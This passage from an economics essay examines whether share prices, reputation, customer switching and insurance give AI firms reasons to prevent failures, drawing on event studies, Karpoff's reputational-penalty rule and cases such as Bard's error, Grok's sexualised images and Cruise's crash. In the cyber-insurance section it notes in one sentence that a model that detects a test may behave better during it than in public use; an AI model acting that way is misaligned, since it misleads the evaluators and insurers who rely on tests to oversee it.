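Song and colleagues also rank types of AI failure by how much they lower the share price. Inaccurate results lower it most, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches and unfair treatment. This order fits the difference between harm to counterparties and harm to third parties. A product that gives wrong answers is worth less to the people who pay for it, whereas a biased hiring tool mainly harms job applicants, who are not the software company's customers. If the ranking is right, investors give firms a stronger reason to make AI accurate than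 to make it safe or fair.

The ranking is less certain than the overall result because it depends on smaller groups. If the 120 failures divided evenly into four types of 30, and returns varied as much as in the earlier example, the average losses for two types would have to differ by about 1.75 percentage points to be significantly different. That is about twice the average loss in the cyberattack study.

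In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found that AI incidents reduced the value of five American firms by an average of 21.04% in the short term. Other financial firms lost 0.13% over three days.

Five firms are too few to show that AI incidents typically cost a company a fifth of its value. If one of them had lost 90% and the other four 3.8% each, the average would still be 21.04%, but the typical firm would have lost less than a fifth of that. The t-statistic in this hypothetical case would be only 1.2, because the five results differ so much. With five firms, an unrelated event such as a bad earnings report or a panic about one bank can also distort the average, whereas such events would largely cancel out in a sample of several hundred. The 21% figure is also about 25 times the average loss from a cyberattack,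 even though a cyberattack can expose all of a bank's customer records.

The same study found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have contributed to this, but firms already short of money may also have tested their systems less and so had more incidents.

Share prices seem to react less to an AI incident if the company has already disclosed that kind of risk. Jiang and co-authors found this in 2026, as reported in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). One explanation is that investors had already allowed for the risk. If they thought there was a 20% chance of a failure that would cost the company $100 million, its market value already reflected an expected loss of $20 million, and the failure would reduce it by only the remaining $80 million. An event study measures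 only the price change when the news arrives, so it understates the full cost of a failure that investors partly expected.

Company size may also explain part of the difference. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, accounted for 87% of the incidents involving a type of risk disclosed in the filings. Unless researchers control for size, comparing disclosed with undisclosed risks therefore partly compares giant companies with smaller ones.

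A company's incentive to prevent failures depends on why the reaction is weaker. If a warning reduces the total loss, a company can protect its share price by adding a paragraph to its annual report, which costs far less than another month of testing. If the shares had already fallen when investors read the warning, the warning only made the loss come earlier, and the company has as much incentive to prevent the failure as before.

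Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Investors mostly learn of AI failures from journalists, regulators and lawsuits. These studies measure how share prices move when a failure becomes public, so their averages leave out failures that nobody publicises. A manager who expects to keep a failure quiet will therefore expect a smaller loss than those averages.

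### Did one wrong answer cost Alphabet $100 billion?

People who argue that AI failures are expensive often cite Alphabet's loss of about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023. Google had just announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. An advertisement for Bard showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken that picture in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares closed almost 8% lower that day.

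The American market fell about 1% that day, leaving an abnormal loss of between 6% and 7% for Alphabet. Its shares typically move by about 2% a day, so a fall that large is very rare without important news.

But other news may also have contributed to the fall. The day before, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, which threatened the business that earned most of Alphabet's profit. On the morning of the fall, Google held an event in Paris that many viewers found thin and hurried. The shares had also risen more than 4% the previous day, so some investors may have been taking profits. An event study can show that 8 February was an unusual day for Alphabet, but we can't tell from daily prices how much of the loss came from the wrong answer about a telescope and how much from new fear about Google's position in search.

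The shares fell another 4% or so on 9 February. By early April they were back at their price before the error, although the market as a whole had hardly moved. This recovery is weak evidence against a lasting loss of $100 billion, because a share that typically moves 2% a day can easily drift by 12% or 13% over 40 trading days, about as much as these shares had to regain.

The error is also hard to call a safety failure, because it injured nobody and the public couldn't yet use Bard. In Song and colleagues' terms, it was a failure of accuracy, and an employee with a search engine could have caught it in a few minutes by checking the advertisement before publication.

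The fall in Google's share price may even weaken the case for a longer delay. If investors sold because Google seemed to be falling behind Microsoft, its managers had reason to release a competitive product sooner, since another month of testing would have left Google further behind.

### When the benchmark moves too

An event study assumes that the failure affects one company and does not move the market index, which is often wrong for AI. For example, Johannesson and colleagues note that shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic introduced a legal tool in February 2026. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reports that IBM's shares fell 13% in the same month after an Anthropic announcement about legacy code, the old software that many companies still run.

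This error can make the estimated loss too small or too large. Suppose a serious failure cuts an AI company's share price by 5%, and the price normally moves one for one with an index of AI firms. If investors conclude that governments will regulate the whole industry more strictly, the index might fall 2%, and the study would report an abnormal loss of only 3%. If they expect customers to move to rivals instead, the index might rise 1%, and the study would report a loss of 6%. Johannesson and colleagues describe the second pattern in 2020, when Intel announced delays to its new chips and shares in its competitor AMD rose.

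Even companies in a study's control group may react to the news being studied. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at news about AI agents in early 2026. Around 24 February, trading rose almost as much in the control group as among the service companies whose business the news threatened, although the most exposed companies had the sharpest price falls.

Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected rivals out of the index, or following prices minute by minute around the news. Researchers can also compare companies that are more and less exposed to AI, which doesn't require an unaffected benchmark. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues did this in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* for Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, because they could not estimate how the Italian market would have moved without the ban. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026)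 uses a similar comparison for the release of new models. Such comparisons show which companies lost more than others, but not any loss they all shared.

### Developers without a share price

Most of the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected for 2016 to 2026 (6,771 of 9,001) involved no company that files with the US securities regulator. They linked OpenAI, which was privately owned, to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic, also private, had one of the highest counts among the companies outside their sample. Because Anthropic had no public share price, researchers could measure how its news affected IBM's shares but not how investors valued Anthropic after its own failures.

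The share price of a listed investor is a poor substitute for that of an unlisted AI developer. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, when Microsoft was worth roughly $4 trillion. If a failure had cut OpenAI's value by $50 billion, Microsoft's stake would have lost $13.5 billion, or about 0.3% of Microsoft's value. A fall that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily changes in Microsoft's share price.

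A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money, but funding rounds are usually months apart. If OpenAI's revenue doubled between two rounds, its valuation could rise sharply even if a failure in that period cost it billions of dollars.

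## Which failures cost a firm its customers

When news of a failure cuts a company's market value by $1 billion, the share price alone doesn't show how much of the loss comes from lost customers and how much from fines and damages. The difference matters because a firm that expects to lose customers after a failure has a reason to invest in safety even where the law is weak.

Since the early 1990s the economist Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors have separated these costs by subtraction:

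reputational loss = total fall in market value − fines, damages and clean-up costs − correction of earlier overpricing

The correction matters mainly in accounting fraud. A company that has exaggerated its profits has overpriced shares, so part of the fall in share price only removes the overpricing. Karpoff attributes the rest to worse terms of trade. Customers buy less or want a discount, suppliers ask for payment sooner, and lenders charge more interest.

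In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff and two colleagues applied the method to companies caught falsifying their accounts. The average company lost 38% of its market value. At that rate, a company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million: about $93 million from the correction of its inflated share price, $33 million from expected legal penalties, and $253 million from lost reputation, which is more than seven times the penalties.

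Because the reputational loss is what remains after the subtraction, it includes any error in the other terms. If investors expect $100 million more in damages than a court eventually awards, the calculation counts the extra $100 million as lost reputation. But there is direct evidence that customers react. Johnson, Xie and Yi (2014), in *Corporate fraud and the value of reputations in the product market*, followed fraudulent firms' yearly dealings with their large customers and found that the customers' reaction raised the firms' selling costs and hurt their operating performance.

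### Customers and strangers

The result for pollution is very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties.

The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. The first report of an allegation cut the share price by an average of 1.69% over two days. In the 148 cases for which Karpoff and colleagues had penalty figures, penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but the share price fell by only 0.62%. Subtracting the penalties from the fall therefore leaves no reputational loss. When they excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the fall remained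 after the subtraction, but this remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages lost more value, but the type of harm made no difference.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on more recent violations, and found no significant reputational loss in either. Average penalties had risen, but more slowly than the companies' market values.

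A statistically insignificant loss isn't necessarily zero. If shares vary by 2% a day, as in the earlier example, a sample of 148 cases could fail to reveal an average reputational loss of nearly 0.5%, or almost $50 million for a company worth $10 billion. That is still far smaller than the loss from accounting fraud.

Polluters and fraudsters differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied firms that British financial regulators had penalised. The regulators announced each case only once, with full details of the penalty, so subtracting the penalty from the total loss gives a more reliable estimate of the reputational loss. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed only misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not misconduct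 that harmed third parties.

### What this predicts for AI

Karpoff's rule is that a firm loses its reputation when it harms the people it trades with, but loses very little of it when it harms strangers. The argument for this rule has four steps.

1. People decide whether to trade with a firm according to how they expect it to treat them.
2. News that the firm has cheated or injured a customer makes other customers expect worse treatment.
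3. News that it has harmed a stranger does not. A builder who buys steel from a polluting mill still gets good steel, and might have to pay more for it if the mill cleaned up.
4. Customers who expect worse treatment can buy elsewhere or demand a lower price.

Each step has exceptions. Some people refuse to deal with a company they consider immoral, however well it treats them. Harm to a stranger can reveal carelessness that also endangers customers. A customer with no good alternative may stay whatever happens.

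Applied to AI, the rule gives these predictions:

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | Predicted reputational loss |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a client's files | The client | Large |
| An assistant leaks its users' conversations | Users | Large |
| A bank's chatbot gives customers false information | The bank and its customers | Large for the bank; for the laboratory, only if the bank can switch models |
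| A companion chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | One user and his family | Uncertain, since other users may not think themselves at risk |
| An image generator makes sexual images of a real person | Usually a stranger | Small |
| Criminals use a cloned voice to steal money | Strangers | Small |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The public | Small |

If the rule holds, customers give a laboratory the least reason to prevent the failures that could do the most harm. A large enough catastrophe would harm customers too, but they could not avoid it by changing supplier. A company that stops renting a dangerous model is just as exposed to a pandemic that someone else uses the model to start.

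### What companies warn investors about

One way to test these predictions is to look at company filings. American listed companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so they should warn about failures that would cost them money but can leave out those that would harm only other people.

Allmendinger and colleagues sorted AI incidents and the warnings in companies' filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations and security weaknesses. For each of the 1,901 incidents they could match, they checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

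The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made an error, broke down or was vulnerable to attack. They did so for 2% of harms to society (4 of 169 incidents), such as disinformation and damage to the news media. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned in advance of the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures but for none of its harms to society.

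Fraud also fits Karpoff's rule. Allmendinger and colleagues had expected companies to treat fraud as a risk to themselves, but in 42% of fraud cases the filings did not mention that type of risk. In most of these cases someone misused the AI system, for instance to run deepfake advertisements for scams on Facebook. The victims lost the money, and the law largely shields the platforms.

This is only indirect evidence about cost. Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies wrote, not what they paid, so an omitted risk may have cost a company nothing, or the company may have chosen not to mention the cost. Lawyers may also copy warnings from other companies' filings. Before 2024, filings covered the risk type in 15% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that demeaned a group of people, and since then they have covered it in 97%. Such incidents can hardly have become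 that much more expensive so quickly.

The categories don't match Karpoff's either. A crash caused by driver-assistance software can count as a system failure whether it injures the driver, who is a customer, or a pedestrian, who isn't. Companies also warn about lawsuits and fines as well as lost sales. The results are therefore better evidence about the internalised share as a whole than about reputation.

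### What deployers suffered

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at text chatbot failures from the deployer's point of view. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 conversations with good evidence of what the chatbot had written. The main harm was damage to reputation in 87% of incidents and legal liability in a little over 10%. Only two cases were mainly financial, and one of those was the fall in Alphabet's shares after Bard's error.

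Le Jeune and colleagues count critical press coverage as damage to reputation, whether or not any customer left, so these numbers are not evidence that AI failures drive customers away. They also found their cases through news sites, social media and a public database of incidents, so almost every case had already attracted bad publicity. If a chatbot gave poor advice and the customers left without complaining in public, the case would not be in the collection.

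The deployers' reactions may be more informative. Deployers changed nothing after 69% of the incidents, fixed the system after 19% and shut it down after 12%. Some may have been unable to fix the system, but a firm losing many customers over a chatbot would probably at least have switched it off. The bad publicity from most of these incidents therefore seems to have driven away few customers.

Research on other corporate scandals does find that some customers leave. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) examined data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events, and found that share prices fell by 1–1.5%. Brands scored lower in consumer surveys after a breach, and companies lost more customers after the other events. The fall in share prices includes any fines investors expected, so the reputational loss in Karpoff's sense would be smaller.

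After breaches, the companies improved their IT security, but they also gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years and increased their political contributions. When a breach exposed employees' records, they raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker. These responses matter for the argument that concern for reputation leads firms to invest in safety, because a donation may be a cheaper way to repair a damaged reputation than a safer product.

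### What users say and what they pay for

Many people say they distrust AI and use it anyway. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users while public opinion of AI was getting worse, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

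Privacy shows the same gap between attitudes and behaviour. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

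Ignorance may explain part of this. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant's maker trains models on their conversations. Those who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and history deletion, and knowing predicted the use of these tools better than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. But the people who care most may also be the ones who look up the policy, so informing everyone else might increase their use of these tools less than the correlation suggests.

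Zou also ran an experiment to estimate how much privacy is worth to users. Each person made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical subscription plans or neither, while the prices and privacy features varied at random. A feature is worth $5 if adding it to a plan attracts as many people as cutting the price by $5. Users valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. Nobody had to pay, so the amounts are more useful for ranking the features than for setting prices.

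Customers would pay most to avoid having staff read their conversations, but a provider may need staff to read suspicious ones to catch people planning a crime.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people made similar choices with real money. They could use a personalised AI shopping assistant that raised their immediate earnings. For some, the assistant might leak their data to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. Others faced a random surcharge of the same size instead. When participants knew that the chance of losing money was 30%, about half used the assistant, whichever risk they faced. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak deterred more people than the threat of a surcharge.

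Participants could also bid for a label showing whether a future AI system would keep their data safe, under rules that made it best to bid what the label was worth to them. On average, they bid more than the label would save them. Each participant was dividing only $2 with the algorithm, but the result suggests that customers may reward safety they can verify, which excludes a month of testing that no outsider can check.

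Trust may bring in more customers without raising the price they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a one-unit rise in trust in AI multiplied the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee for an AI agent by 1.52. If half of a group would otherwise pay, that would raise the share to about 60%. Among people willing to pay, trust had no significant effect on the amount.

The privacy features in these experiments all protect the buyer. Someone who would pay $11.20 a month to keep reviewers from reading her conversations might pay nothing to stop the same model from helping to defraud a stranger.

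### The switch from ChatGPT to Claude

The largest known episode of users changing AI supplier in protest came in early 2026, and it did not follow a product failure. Anthropic lost its contract with the US Defense Department on 27 February after refusing to loosen its limits on military use, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department the next day. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower:

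| US app data | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% in a day |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 775% in a day |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | Down 2% on the previous week |
| Claude downloads, 27 and 28 February | Up 37%, then another 51% |
| Claude daily users, 27 February to 1 March | Up 12%, 5% and 8% on successive days |

Few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so the widely reported 295% rise in uninstalls may have had little effect on the number of users. The 2% fall is a better guide to what OpenAI lost, but it may overstate the loss because Lee appears to compare a Sunday with a Monday, when more people use ChatGPT for work. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17% on the same comparison.

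The episode mattered far more to Anthropic. Claude's daily users rose by about 27% in three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.5% of its users even if all of Claude's new users had come from ChatGPT.

*For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May. Claude had 10.3%. The change cannot be attributed to the protest alone. ChatGPT had begun to show advertisements, and Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials had already raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) notes that consumers were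 also increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute. ChatGPT still had 62% more monthly users than a year earlier.

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, says that 4 million people joined. In Zou's survey, a quarter of ChatGPT users paid for their own plan. If the same share of those who joined had been paying $20 a month, and all of them left for good, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or less than 2% of its 2025 revenue. That would pay for a good deal of safety work, but many of those who joined probably never paid, or came back.

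Leaving was also easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that active users had an average of 2.8 AI platforms, so many of those who left ChatGPT probably had another assistant already. If most customers cared much about harm to strangers, OpenAI should have lost more customers than it did after a widely reported dispute, given how easily they could switch.

Still, the strict form of Karpoff's rule predicts that no customers would have switched, because OpenAI had not harmed them. Some people evidently do leave a company over what it might help others do to third parties. But they were reacting to a dispute they could understand from a headline, and few customers will ever hear that a laboratory has cut a month from its testing.

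### What business customers ask for

A large business customer is in a stronger position than an individual user because it can employ experts to examine a model, put its demands in a contract and take millions of dollars elsewhere. In May 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI launched a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on those customers' data. Many other companies shared Samsung's worry about confidential data, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to address it.

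Business buyers commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how the supplier protects customers' data. Some now also ask AI suppliers for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To certify a supplier under that standard, an auditor checks its procedures, not whether a particular model is safe.

These demands mostly protect the buyer. A bank renting a model will ask how often the model invents facts and who can see the bank's data, but it has little commercial reason to ask whether the laboratory tested the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons. The law can give buyers a reason to care about harm to other people. If rejected loan applicants can sue the bank for discrimination, the bank will want evidence that the model treats applicants fairly, and a laboratory that can't supply it may lose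 the contract.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. On 6 January 2026, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI the following month.

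People also kept using Grok. In Zou's June survey, 20% of American AI users had used it in the previous month, although only 1.8% used it as their main assistant. About a fifth of Grok's users had a paid plan.

This fits Karpoff's rule, since most of the victims were not Grok's customers. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Investors had probably agreed to most of the funding before the scandal began, and Musk controlled both sides of the sale to SpaceX, so neither the funding nor the sale is a good measure of outsiders' views. Zou's figures cover only one month, five months after the scandal, and can't show how many people would have used Grok if the scandal hadn't happened.

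Many victims had accounts on X, which xAI owned, so they were counterparties of a sort. But closing an account would not have protected them, since anyone with a copy of a photograph could still upload it. Karpoff's argument assumes that customers leave to avoid being harmed themselves, and they have much less reason to leave when doing so doesn't reduce the danger.

Some of Grok's other users wanted the images. In early January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so for a few days a paid product included the ability to make them. The company might have lost some of those subscribers if it had had better safeguards.

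Governments applied most of the pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The EU's new ban gives every provider a legal reason to prevent such images.

### Cruise's lost permits

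Cruise seems to contradict the rule, because the person it harmed was not a passenger. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about six metres while pulling over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. Allmendinger and colleagues note that it also recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. In December 2024 its parent, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

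Cruise's known fines came to about $2.1 million. Karpoff's formula subtracts these and the pedestrian's settlement from the value of the lost business. By this measure, almost the whole loss appears to be reputational, even though the pedestrian was not a customer.

The formula is misleading here because it has no term for a lost permit. California's decision was a legal sanction, though not a fine, and it would have stopped the service even if every passenger had wanted to keep riding. If losing the permits counts as a legal penalty, Cruise looks more like the polluters, whose losses came from the law.

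Cruise had also damaged its relationship with regulators. The department accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal investigators a false report. Regulators rely on a firm's honesty when they decide whether to let it operate, so a regulator who thinks a firm has misled them has much the same reason to stop dealing with it as a cheated customer does.

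The accident also exposed a fault in the product, because the software had failed to recognise that a person was under the car. That would worry a passenger or an investor as much as a pedestrian. The case is an exception to the third step of Karpoff's argument, and the exception probably applies to many physical AI systems, because the same fault can injure people inside and outside a vehicle.

The accident's influence on General Motors' decision to end the funding is harder to judge. The company waited 14 months after the accident and cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise had been losing more than $2 billion a year. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident, so General Motors might have given up on robotaxis anyway.

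An AI laboratory has less to fear from a regulator than Cruise did. Cruise needed a permit to carry passengers, but California and New York let laboratories release language models without one. The Senate draft would put laboratories in a similar position to Cruise by letting federal officials block unsafe models.

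## How insurance changes the incentive

A company can pass much of the cost of a failure to an insurer. If it settles lawsuits with the insurer's money, it has less to gain from avoiding them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer has its own money at stake, so it can charge careless companies more, refuse to cover them, or demand safeguards before selling a policy.

### When a discount makes safety work worth buying

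The company in the earlier examples has a 20% chance each year of a failure that does $100 million of harm. Suppose the law makes it pay for all the harm. Spending a first $1 million on extra safety work lowers the chance to 13.3%. This saves an uninsured company $6.7 million in expected damages, so it does the work.

Suppose the company buys full cover for $22 million a year, of which $20 million pays for expected claims and $2 million for the insurer's costs and profit. If the premium doesn't depend on safety work, the work saves the insurer $6.7 million and the company nothing, so the company doesn't do it. Any discount above the work's $1 million cost gives the company a reason to do it. With a $3 million discount, the company gains $2 million and the insurer still gains $3.7 million.

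The part of the saving that the insurer passes on to the company works like the internalised share. So does a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the company still pays.

| Insurance | What the first extra $1m saves the company | Extra safety spending | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.7m | $4.32m | 6.3% |
| Full cover, flat premium | nothing | nothing | 20% |
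| Flat premium, but the company pays a quarter of each loss | $1.7m | $1.16m | 12.6% |
| Full cover, with half the insurer's saving passed on | $3.3m | $2.47m | 8.9% |
| Full cover, with the whole saving passed on | $6.7m | $4.32m | 6.3% |

An insurer can only give a discount for safety work it can check. It also has no reason to care about harm that nobody can make its customer pay for. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, even a perfectly priced premium leads the company to spend just $1.16 million on safety. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn the state's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability.

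### The case for insurers as private regulators

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurers can more than offset the moral hazard they create. His main claim is that insurance improves safety when firms were already taking too little care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

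Firms take too little care partly because safety research also helps their competitors. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would cut expected damages by $4 million at each of five laboratories. No laboratory would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $20 million in claims. Trout gives fire insurance as a precedent. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers most of the street gets most of that benefit.

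He also thinks young companies tend to ignore unlikely disasters. A premium turns a possible lawsuit into a yearly bill, which is harder for managers to overlook. Even a crude premium that depends only on a firm's size or number of users makes rapid expansion more expensive. But it gives the firm no reason to run another month of tests, because the tests don't change the bill.

### What happened with cyber insurance

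Officials once had the same hopes for insurance against hacking. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, expecting insurers to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to improve security.

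Insurers had little to base their prices on. The law required companies to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks, and most companies kept quiet about the rest. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, surprised insurers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, also by Schwarcz and Wolff, recounts that many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled.

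Insurers also struggled to tell a well-protected company from a badly protected one. They relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) while leaving it off for some old accounts. An insurer that wanted to inspect the systems properly risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, which is close to the flat premium in the table.

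Insurers learned little about which safeguards worked, even from claims. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record what had gone wrong, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record. Leaving this out protected the policyholder from damages but made the next attack harder to prevent.

These articles describe how insurers behaved, but neither compares the number of attacks on insured and uninsured companies. They are therefore stronger evidence that insurers offered weak incentives than that insurance had no effect on security.

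Some later developments are more encouraging. Trout says insurers now scan policyholders' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, and agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is now profitable. This shows that insurers collect enough in premiums to cover their total costs, which they could do without making any customer safer.

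AI may be easier to assess than cyber risk in one respect, because an insurer can cheaply test how a live model responds to attacks. But laboratories update their models far more often than insurers renew policies, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in public use. The cyber controls that insurers learned to demand may also do little to reduce AI risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

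### Insurers' exclusions

Most business policies never mentioned AI, so insurers covered AI losses by default. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had not priced.

*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) notes that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators in late 2025 for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer that hadn't used AI could lose cover because a plaintiff alleged that it had.

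By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. The 80% figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show whether each of the three original requests was approved. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

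Smaller insurers can copy standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability policies follow. It introduced optional AI exclusions in January 2026. Its form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons says the form defines generative AI as a machine-based system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. Lawyers will probably argue over how large a part AI must play. If an engineer uses a chatbot to draft one page of a manual and a machine later injures someone, the insurer and the engineer's firm could each make a reasonable case about whether the exclusion applies.

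Insurers have retreated less from AI risk than a table reproduced by CSIS may suggest. The table, from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those policies were never meant to cover the risk in question. Patent claims, for example, need a specialist policy whether or not AI is involved. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026.

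An insurance exclusion removes moral hazard because the company again has to pay for its own failures. A bank that loses cover for its chatbot has more reason to test it and to pay extra for a safer model, since the bank probably can't recover more than a year's fees under its contract with the laboratory. For this reason, Riedenstein expects insurers' withdrawal of cover to push companies towards better safety standards.

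That depends on managers knowing that they have lost the cover. Kenneally says many companies have lost it without realising. Such a company will behave as though it were insured until it makes a claim, and may then be unable to pay its victims. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad. Marsh earns money by selling cover, but the warning seems fair when a policy's meaning depends on the words "arising out of".

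### Specialist policies and what they require

A few insurers sell cover written for AI, and their requirements vary a great deal:

- Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself.
- Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a model first and pays out if it later performs much worse than it did in the tests.
- AIUC ties its cover to its own standard, which includes repeated adversarial testing.
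- Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI.

Performance policies come closest to the risk-based premium in the table, because the insurer measures the performance it insures. They mostly protect the buyer against a product's wrong answers, which customers already have reason to complain about.

Questionnaires are much cheaper and probably more common. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe insurers asking professional firms about acceptable-use policies, staff training and human review of AI output. A firm can have all three and still use a bad model. This approach looks much like early cyber insurance.

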